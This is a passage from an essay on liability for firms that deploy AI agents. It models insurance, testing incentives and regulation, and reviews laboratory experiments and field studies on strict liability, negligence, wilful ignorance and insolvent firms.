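Insurance could restore the incentive, because an insurer can pay $5 million. But the firms least able to pay damages themselves have the least reason to buy it. A fair premium for covering the untested agent in full would be $100,000 a year, and $90,000 of that would pay for losses that the firm would otherwise leave with the supplier. Shavell showed that a risk-neutral firm in this position never buys cover, and that a risk-averse firm buys it only if its assets exceed a certain level.

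The law can require firms to carry liability insurance. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, Shavell (2005) concluded that this tends to make firms more careful if insurers can observe how much care they take, and less careful if insurers cannot. The requirement may also keep out some firms that ought to be in business, such as a start-up that has a useful product but cannot afford the premiums.

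Whether compulsory insurance works for the 20-person firm depends on how the insurer prices it. If the insurer charges $100,000 for an untested agent and an average of $10,000 for one that the firm has tested and, if necessary, restricted, the firm again faces the same figures as society. It therefore tests, and its own $500,000 no longer affects that decision.

If the insurer charges every firm the same premium, the $30,000 test does not lower it. Insurers usually respond to this problem by making the customer pay part of each loss. That does not help here, because the firm would have to cover about $2.8 million of each loss before the test paid for itself, and it has only $500,000.

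Much therefore depends on what an insurer can easily check. In Shavell's example, a power company's insurer can easily confirm that the company has installed a safety device, but not how well it trains its operators. A software insurer can similarly ask for a test report or try the network block itself, but would find it harder to learn whether anybody reads the logs. The report may also come from a bad test, which an insurer that knows little about AI may not recognise. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI losses, which leaves the firm with its original incentives.

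Bajtelsmit and Thistle identify a problem that remains even when the insurer prices everything correctly. It affects people who dislike risk, as most founders do when the business is most of what they own. Suppose the founder's firm has grown and could now pay $5 million. Without a test, she can buy full cover for $100,000. With one, she has a 90% chance of paying only $30,000 for the test and a 10% chance of paying $330,000 for the test, the restrictions and a $100,000 premium for the remaining risk. Testing costs $60,000 on average, but she may prefer the certain $100,000. Economists call the risk of discovering that one belongs to a category that is expensive to insure *classification risk*.

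Their model deals with how severe an accident would be, not whether the hazard exists, but the same reasoning applies. They found that under strict liability, risk-averse people without insurance still choose to learn, because staying ignorant is a safe option only if they can buy insurance.

An insurer could remove the difficulty by charging $30,000 to any firm that tests, then paying for the restrictions if the test finds something and for any break-in that follows. The founder's total cost would be $60,000 whatever the result, so she would have no reason to fear it. Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe a contract of this kind, which gives a rebate to customers who learn that they are dangerous and take extra care. The insurer must be able to verify both the test and the restrictions, so this contract would suit a network block better than a promise to watch the agent more closely.

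### Hazards that nobody expects

Whether the founder tests depends on how likely she thinks the hazard is. With the original figures and enough money to pay, strict liability leads her to test if she believes the chance of the hazard is at least 4.3%. If she thinks it is 1%, she expects to lose $10,000 by ignoring it and $33,000 by testing, so she makes the wrong choice in good faith and doesn't test. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that underestimating a risk in this way widens the gap that limited assets create.

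His model also allows for injurers who are never sued. If *q* is the chance that a victim brings a claim, the firm minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *w*). A supplier who finds an intruder in its system may never learn that it was a maintenance agent, in which case the firm never pays. In the running example, a solvent firm stops testing once *q* falls below about 56%. Courts could compensate by multiplying damages by 1/*q*, which at a 40% chance of a claim means awarding $12.5 million for a $5 million loss. This would correct the incentives of a bank but would not change those of a firm with $500,000.

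If the $30,000 test detected the hazard less than 43% of the time, it would not be worth buying, either for a solvent firm under strict liability or for society. A test with the 1 in 10 chance of success assumed earlier would save only $7,000 on average.

No liability rule can make a firm test for a hazard that nobody has imagined, so excusing the firm does little to reduce testing. As far as deterrence is concerned, the founder's ignorance is a better excuse here than in any other case the theory covers. Strict liability may still discourage her from selling a kind of product that tends to produce surprises, and it still compensates the supplier.

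The argument is weaker for a firm that can add to existing knowledge through research. Shavell notes that courts find it hard to include research and development in a standard of care, so a negligence rule gives a company little credit for it. Under strict liability, a company avoids paying damages for every accident its research prevents. This difference matters a great deal for a developer with a safety laboratory but hardly at all for a 20-person firm that installs updates.

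All of these predictions assume that firms calculate roughly as the model says, which experiments and field studies can check.

### Requiring the test

If a firm cannot pay for the harm it does, a legislature can order it to test. Shavell's 1983 model compares such regulation with liability. Regulation does better when firms have few assets or rarely face claims, while liability does better when firms can pay and differ a lot, because each firm knows its own circumstances and the regulator does not. Using both is often best. The regulator can then set a lower minimum than it would without liability, since liability will lead the more dangerous firms to exceed it.

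A single testing rule for every integrator would waste some money. If a firm's agent could do at most $1 million of harm, the $200,000 restriction would prevent only $180,000 of expected loss even if a test found the hazard. The test could not change what the firm should do, so the $30,000 the rule would cost it would be wasted. A bank that could cause $50 million of harm needs a much more thorough test than the rule requires, and liability has to give it the incentive to run one.

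But a regulator may know things that a founder does not. Shavell extended the model to a danger that only the regulator understands, and found that regulation could then correct the careless choices of firms that underestimate it. For example, a regulator that has studied hundreds of AI agents might know that the chance of the hazard is 10% when the founder thinks it is 1%.

A fine for not testing can also give a poor firm a reason to test, because the fine can be far less than $5 million. If inspectors visit one firm in four and the fine is $150,000, a firm that skips the test expects to lose $37,500. That is more than the test costs, so the founder will test.

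The founder may then do nothing with the result, since restricting the agent still costs her more than her expected losses. To change her mind, a fine would have to exceed $440,000, nearly everything the firm owns. An inspector with the power to stop sales would be more effective. The threat of a conviction, which Shavell lists among the responses to firms that cannot pay, might be too. Once the law requires the test, a crime that depends on actual knowledge no longer gives her a reason to avoid testing, and she would know the result when deciding whether to release the agent.

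## What experiments and field studies show about strict liability and precaution

The economic model predicts that strict liability and a negligence rule with the right standard of care make firms equally careful, provided they know the odds of an accident and can pay for the harm. Researchers have tested this mostly in laboratory games where university students play for a few euros. Experimenters can see exactly how much each player spends on safety, but outsiders can rarely see what a company spends, so field studies usually have to infer it from accidents.

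In most of the experiments, participants were told how likely an accident was. The results are therefore evidence of what a founder might do about a danger she understands, but few of them help predict whether she would pay to discover one.

### Strict liability against negligence

Negligence worked better than strict liability in the earliest experiment, *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (Kornhauser and Schotter, 1990). Participants repeatedly chose how much to spend on avoiding an accident. According to the summary in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013), participants under negligence kept to the required level of care for 35 rounds, as long as that level was not much above the best one. Under strict liability, they spent too much in the early rounds and too little in the later ones.

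Negligence may have done better because it sets a specific level of precaution, while strict liability leaves people to work out the level themselves. If so, integrators cannot count on the same benefit until courts have decided how much testing is enough.

In that experiment, the person who caused the accident paid for it and nobody else lost anything, so Angelova and colleagues added a victim. They recruited 192 students in Jena, Germany, and 180 of them reached the main stage after earning their starting money by adding up numbers. Each potential injurer had 40 units, worth about €6.70. Every round carried a 5% chance of an accident that would wipe out another student's money, and the injurer could pay one unit to cut that chance to 1%. All the students decided as if they were the injurer and learned their role only afterwards.

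A selfish participant who calculated correctly would always pay for safety if he were liable, because each unit he spent would save him at least 1.2 units in expected damages, and would never pay if he were not. The table shows the average share of rounds in which students actually paid.

| Rule | Injurer could cover the whole loss | Injurer could not | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 47% | 53% | 50% |
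| Strict liability | 68% | 64% | 66% |
| Negligence | 69% | 72% | 70% |

Students were clearly more careful under either rule than under no liability, but the difference between the two rules was small enough to be due to chance. They could only choose whether to pay, so the experiment could have missed the kind of drift that Kornhauser and Schotter saw.

Liability changed behavior less than the model predicts, because students paid for safety half the time even without it. Without liability, students who rated themselves as more selfish paid less often, but under either liability rule the self-rating made no difference. The researchers conclude that liability works mainly by bringing selfish people up to the level of everyone else. The students rated themselves after the game, so some may have described themselves to fit their choices. If managers who answer to investors behave more like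 the selfish students, liability matters more for companies than the averages suggest.

The experiment did not really test whether injurers who cannot pay in full take less care. The table seems to show no difference, which would help the case for holding small integrators liable, but students who could not cover the loss of 50 units still had up to 40. On the conditions in the previous section, limited funds should discourage care only below 25 units under strict liability and 20 under negligence. The 20-person firm can pay a tenth of a $5 million loss, and no student was nearly that poor relative to the loss.

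### Rules that courts enforce only half the time

A supplier may never find out whose agent broke into its system, so the firm that deployed the agent may never face a claim. In *Laws and Norms*, Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019) tested how 196 participants in Québec and Strasbourg responded to a weakly enforced rule.

Participants played in groups of four. In each round they could take a harmless action that earned 6 units, or a harmful one that took 4 units from each of the other three players. The harmful action earned 14, 16, 20 or 22 units, depending on luck. After subtracting the 12 units the others lost, it was wasteful at the two lower values, because the group gained less than the 6 units from the harmless action, and worthwhile at the two higher ones. Under strict liability, a player who took the harmful action always owed the 12 units, while under negligence he owed them only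 if the action was wasteful.

In some sessions the computer enforced the rule every time, and in others only half the time. With half enforcement, the expected payment was 6 units, less than the smallest gain from the harmful action, so a selfish player would have ignored the law. The law still deterred many players. When the harmful action earned 14 units, 88% chose it with no law, compared with 54% under half-enforced negligence and 42% under half-enforced strict liability. At 16 units, the shares were 97%, 75% and 64%. Full enforcement reduced the share to below 20% under both rules.

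Even a weak rule discouraged harm, and strict liability discouraged it more than negligence did. But strict liability also deterred worthwhile actions. When the harmful action earned 20 units, a player under strict liability could compensate everyone and still profit. Yet with half enforcement, only 84% took it, compared with 99% under negligence. With full enforcement, the figures were 83% and 94%.

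This result adds to Ramakrishnan's worry that strict liability suppresses useful products. His argument depends on benefits that go to strangers, and this game had none. Some people seem reluctant to do something they will be held liable for, even when it is profitable. A founder who felt this way might drop a product that she could sell at a profit after covering all its damage. It is unclear whether a board of directors would feel the same reluctance.

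Participants could also send each other disapproval points and, later, impose small fines that cost both players money. They disapproved of people who had caused losses, and it made little difference whether the harmful action was worthwhile for the group or whether the person had paid compensation. Participants didn't make the sharp distinction that lawyers do between paying damages and being blamed, so customers may still think an integrator did something wrong even if it pays in full under a no-fault rule.

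The researchers estimated that people gave the losses of others 28% as much weight as their own gains when there was no law, 37% under negligence and 50% under strict liability. The difference between negligence and strict liability was no longer statistically significant after they accounted for differences between individuals. The safer conclusion is that people cared more about others with a liability rule than without one.

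### Where the money goes

Economic theory treats a fine and a damages payment of equal size as the same to the payer, regardless of who receives the money. Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach (2020) tested this in *Fines versus Damages* with 308 participants in Bonn, half of them in the role of potential injurers.

In the game, an accident cost the victim 300 points, and the injurer could spend up to 240 points to make one less likely. An accident was certain if he spent nothing, 60% likely if he spent 60 points, and 20% likely if he spent 240. After an accident, he paid nothing in one version, 270 points to the victim in another, and 270 points to a charity in a third. The charity stood in for the state, which spends fines on public purposes.

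| After an accident, the injurer pays | Average spending on care |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49 points |
| 270 points to a charity (a fine) | 99 points |
| 270 points to the victim (damages) | 125 points |

A participant who cared only about their own money would have spent nothing in the first version and 45 points in the other two. Participants were much more careful than self-interest required, and more careful when the victim would get the money.

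Injurers in this game lost little by being too careful. Spending 120 points on precaution instead of 45 raised an injurer's expected costs from about 220 points to 236, a difference worth roughly 30 cents. A founder deciding whether to spend $200,000 on restricting her AI agent has a much better reason to calculate how much precaution is worthwhile.

In a follow-up, the researchers shared the fines among all participants instead of giving them to charity, and the gap between fines and damages disappeared. One likely explanation is that an accident seems less bad if some good comes of it. If that holds outside the laboratory, a legislature should be wary of announcing that integrators' fines will pay for something popular, such as AI safety research.

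Baumann and colleagues also cite contrary findings. In a 2008 survey by Feldman and Teichman, people said they would be more willing to continue a harmful activity if the payment went to the victim rather than the state, perhaps because compensation felt like a price. Desmet and colleagues (2022) found signs that a fine deterred lying better than compensation did when people played the game several times. Lying breaks an obvious moral rule, while deciding how much to spend on safety is a matter of degree, so both results may be right.

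None of this is strong evidence that one sanction deters integrators better than the other. The Bonn experiment called its players Person A and Person B, and it had none of the prosecutors, trials or press coverage that would come with a real fine on the 20-person firm.

### When nobody knows the odds

*Risk, Ambiguity and Efficient Liability Rules* (Lampach, Boun My and Spaeter, 2016) reports the experiment that most closely matches the situation of an uninformed integrator. It tested 160 students in Strasbourg under strict liability. In each of ten rounds, an injurer had 80 units and could spend 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of them on prevention. An accident destroyed another student's 90 units.

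Half of the students had unlimited liability. They owed the full 90 units after an accident, even if they had to pay part of it from a separate fee of 100 units they had received for turning up. The other half had limited liability and owed only what remained of their 80 units, like a company that goes bankrupt.

The researchers also varied what students knew. Some knew exactly how spending changed the chance of an accident, which was about 87% with no prevention, 59% after spending 20 units and 38% after spending 40. The rest knew only that the computer would use one of five sets of odds, and that one was more likely than the others.

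| Average spending on prevention | Known odds | Unknown odds |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited liability | 23.40 | 28.85 |
| Limited liability | 33.00 | 28.50 |

The effect of ignorance depended on what the students stood to lose. Those who would have to pay in full spent about 23% more when they did not know the odds, while those who could go bankrupt spent about 14% less. The bank in the running example resembles the first group, and the 20-person firm the second. This is modest evidence that not knowing the odds leads firms like the founder's to take less care. The increase under unlimited liability passed both of the researchers' statistical tests, one of them barely, and the fall under limited liability passed only one.

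When the odds were known, students who could go bankrupt spent more on care than those who could not. The researchers had predicted this, following MacMinn's reasoning that the money a bankrupt injurer spends on care would otherwise go to the victim. But the prediction rested on a very small difference in average payoff. With limited liability, a student who spent 20 units and one who spent 40 would each end up with about 24.8 units on average. Something other than self-interest may have influenced the choice, and students who disliked inequality tended to spend more.

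The students were also much less ignorant than the founder. In all five sets of odds, an accident was between 77% and 97% likely without prevention, so every student knew that the danger was large, whereas the founder may not know that there is any danger. The students also couldn't buy information, so the experiment shows how people act when they can't learn more about a risk, but not whether they would pay to learn more if they could.

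### Choosing not to know

Other researchers have studied that choice directly, though without a liability rule. The standard design comes from *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), in which each participant chose between $6 and $5 for herself. In the baseline version, taking $6 left a stranger with $1, and taking $5 left the stranger with $5. About three quarters of the participants chose the $5.

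In another version, a coin toss decided whether taking the $6 hurt the stranger or helped him. The participant could find out which by clicking a button, for free, before choosing. Over 40% didn't click, and many of them took the $6 without ever learning whether it had hurt the stranger. In the pairs where taking the $6 did hurt the stranger, well under half of the participants made the generous choice.

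In *Ignorance by Choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) combined the results of experiments of this type, with a total of 6,531 participants. About 40% avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect someone else. People behaved generously 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid the information than when the experimenter gave it to them.

These results are the most direct evidence in this section on whether people will investigate risks. In the economic model, a founder skips the $30,000 test because it costs more than it saves her. The experiments suggest that some people would skip even a free test, because learning the truth would force them to give something up or admit to themselves that they were harming somebody. A rule that requires actual knowledge for liability would give them a legal reason to avoid testing as well. Strict liability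 would remove that legal reason, but the founder might still prefer not to know.

Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014) let bystanders punish participants afterwards. The bystanders gave lighter punishments to participants who harmed a stranger after choosing not to look at the consequences than to those who looked and went ahead. If judges and jurors feel the same way, wilful blindness will work better as a defence than the law intends.

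Participants in these games played for a few dollars and made their decisions without colleagues. In a company, the engineer who could run a test may not be the person who wants to avoid the result, and may run it anyway. None of the experiments imposed liability, so they cannot show how much a strict rule would reduce this avoidance of information.

### A rich defendant and a poor one

When a developer and an integrator both contribute to a loss, the liability rule determines whether the richer company pays the share that the poorer one cannot. In *Efficiency of sharing liability rules*, Garcia, Jacob and Lambert (2021) tested both options with 240 students in Strasbourg, who were paired to act as two polluting firms.

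The two firms caused a loss of 500 units if neither spent anything on prevention, and each could spend up to 23 units of effort to reduce it. Society would have done best if each had spent about 13. Each firm owed half of the remaining loss, and liability was joint and several in some sessions and several only in the others.

| Assets of the two firms | Rule | Richer firm's effort | Poorer firm's effort | Average loss |
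|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 20 | Joint and several | 15.9 | 3.1 | 104 |
| 120 and 20 | Several | 15.5 | 0.9 | 108 |
| 120 and 55 | Joint and several | 13.1 | 9.0 | 62 |
| 120 and 55 | Several | 12.6 | 7.8 | 78 |
| 80 and 20 | Joint and several | 2.1 | 0.6 | 423 |
| 80 and 20 | Several | 3.4 | 1.4 | 394 |

The pair with 120 and 20 units most closely resembles a solvent developer and a 20-person integrator. The poorer firm made very little effort under either rule, as theory predicts. The richer firm made more effort than was best for society, to make up for its partner. Theory also predicted that joint and several liability would raise the richer firm's effort much further, to 19.6 compared with 16.1, but it did not. These results, which come from students, give little support to developers who warn that joint liability will make them wildly overcautious.

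The researchers still prefer several liability when one firm is insolvent, because everyone's combined gains and losses came to 171 units, compared with 162 under the other rule. That total doesn't show who bears the loss. With the average losses in the table, victims would have been about 34 units short under several liability and fully compensated under the other rule. Someone who cares about the supplier's $5 million as well as efficiency could reasonably choose differently.

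When both firms could pay their shares, joint and several liability did better, although there is no theoretical reason why it should. The researchers suggest that lawmakers choose the rule based on how much capital an industry's firms have. That would be awkward for AI, where one supply chain can include a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars and another worth $500,000.

The two firms in the game differed only in wealth, and either could do the other's work. But a developer can't replace an integrator, since only the integrator can restrict what its agent contacts. The experiment may therefore understate the danger of a careless, insolvent integrator.

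### Toxic spills in American states

The best-known field evidence is about hazardous waste. In 1980, Congress made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up the worst contaminated sites, and states then passed their own laws for the rest. Twenty-seven states had strict liability in 1987 and 40 had it by 1995, while the others held polluters liable only for negligence. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, used these differences to test whether strict liability made firms more careful.

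Researchers could not observe what firms spent on safety, so they counted the people injured in chemical spills at industrial sites in each state from 1987 to 1995. Their findings changed completely as they refined the method.

| Method | Injuries in a state with strict liability, compared with a similar state using negligence |
|---|---|
| Compare states, allowing for industry, population and politics | More than twice as many |
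| Also allow for each state's permanent peculiarities | About 40% more |
| Also model why states adopted strict liability | About half as many |

In the first result, accidents probably led states to adopt strict liability, rather than strict liability causing accidents. States that had recently had many spills and injuries were much more likely to adopt it, so the strict states were already more dangerous before they changed their laws.

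Controlling for permanent differences between states, such as Louisiana having more chemical plants than Vermont, removes part of the problem. It works less well when a state's industry becomes more dangerous and legislators respond with a stricter law, because the law and the extra injuries then appear at the same time.

Alberini and Austin therefore first predicted how likely each state was to have strict liability in a given year, based on past spills, past injuries, education, industry and other features. They then compared injuries with this predicted likelihood instead of the actual law, and the sign of the relationship between strict liability and injuries reversed.

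The reversal is believable, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The method is valid only if the features that predict the law affect injuries only through the law, but past injuries surely help predict present ones whatever the law is. The software also failed to produce the margins of error designed for a two-step calculation, so the researchers used a general-purpose substitute.

In another check, limited to the strict states, the drop was much smaller. Injuries fell by about 2% for each year the law had been in force, or roughly 10% in five years. The two results may be compatible, since general trends over time offset some of the larger one, but "about half" is probably too high an estimate to base policy on. The injuries were also unevenly distributed. The average state had 13 a year, and a few had so many that they could easily sway the results.

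### Risky work moves to small firms

The study's finding about company size may matter more for integrators than its headline result. In states with strict liability, a 1% increase in the number of plants with fewer than 20 employees was associated with a 1.24% increase in injuries, while the number of larger plants made no difference. In negligence states the pattern was reversed, and a 1% increase in the number of larger plants was associated with a 1.73% increase in injuries.

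Alberini and Austin think that strict liability led big companies to hand dangerous work to small ones, which had too little money to fear a lawsuit. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) had similarly found that, after strict liability arrived, many small firms entered industries where workers were exposed to harmful substances.

They give an extreme example of this from before the state laws. In 1973, Allied Chemical contracted out production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Allied sold the firm the raw materials and bought back the pesticide. Kepone dust covered the factory floor, and fumes from the plant sometimes stopped traffic outside. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the firm was worth $32 by then and never paid.

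A bank that wanted an unattended agent but feared strict liability could do much the same by commissioning the agent from a five-person vendor and letting the vendor's name appear on it. Compulsory insurance would make this less attractive, and so would a rule that held the bank responsible for giving hazardous work to a firm that plainly could not pay, much as Justice Dickson proposed for industrial waste.

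The evidence for this shift is indirect because Alberini and Austin did not observe companies moving work to smaller ones. They found only that injuries were associated with small plants under one law and with large plants under the other. Plants with fewer than 20 workers make up about two thirds of American manufacturing plants, and they differ from large ones in many ways besides their ability to pay.

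The same regressions suggest that injuries were lower in states that could charge uncooperative polluters punitive damages, which would support Weil's view. But that estimate comes from the first, uncorrected method, which was probably wrong about strict liability, so there is no good reason to trust it on punitive damages.

The spill study is of limited use as evidence about ignorance. A chemical plant's owner already knows that chlorine is poisonous and that tanks leak, so the law can only change how well he maintains the tank. An integrator with an untested model may first have to discover that the model has a hazardous capability.

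### When liability reaches the supplier

Liability can also affect firms that nobody sues. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied what happened after jaw implants made by Vitek failed. Vitek had gone bankrupt, so patients could collect little from it and sued DuPont, which had supplied the raw material. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants, a market where their sales were tiny compared with the cost of defending the lawsuits.

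Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical technology and found that implant patenting fell substantially after the liability risk to material suppliers rose. Patenting of the materials did not change noticeably. So innovation suffered at the companies further down the chain, which needed the materials and had not necessarily done anything wrong. In 1998 Congress passed a law to protect the suppliers.

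The case closely resembles the running example. Vitek was an integrator that could not pay damages, and DuPont was in a developer's position. DuPont's reaction supports the worry that liability would make developers avoid small integrators. The comparison is weaker for a large AI developer, because integrators are a major source of its income, while implants were a trivial part of DuPont's. It is stronger for a company that publishes weights for free and earns nothing from the firms that use them.

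The drop in patents is also ambiguous, because some of the implants that nobody invented might have helped patients, others might have failed like Vitek's, and patent counts cannot separate the two.

### What a test on integrators would need

None of these studies involved an AI company, but researchers could adapt the laboratory games to integrators without much expense. They could tell participants that their product has a 10% chance of being dangerous, offer to sell them a test, and cap their losses. Different groups would face strict liability, negligence that counts a failure to test as a fault, or liability only for actual knowledge. The economic model predicts that nobody in the last group would buy the test, and the experiments on chosen ignorance suggest that some of that group would refuse it even if it were free.

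Field evidence may eventually come from Europe, where some countries will probably keep the state-of-the-art defence in the new Product Liability Directive and others will not. Economists could compare incidents in the two groups, as Alberini and Austin compared spills. They would have to allow for the same problem, since a government that removes the defence for AI agents will probably do so because agents have already caused trouble there. They would also need a count of break-ins that identified the integrator responsible.
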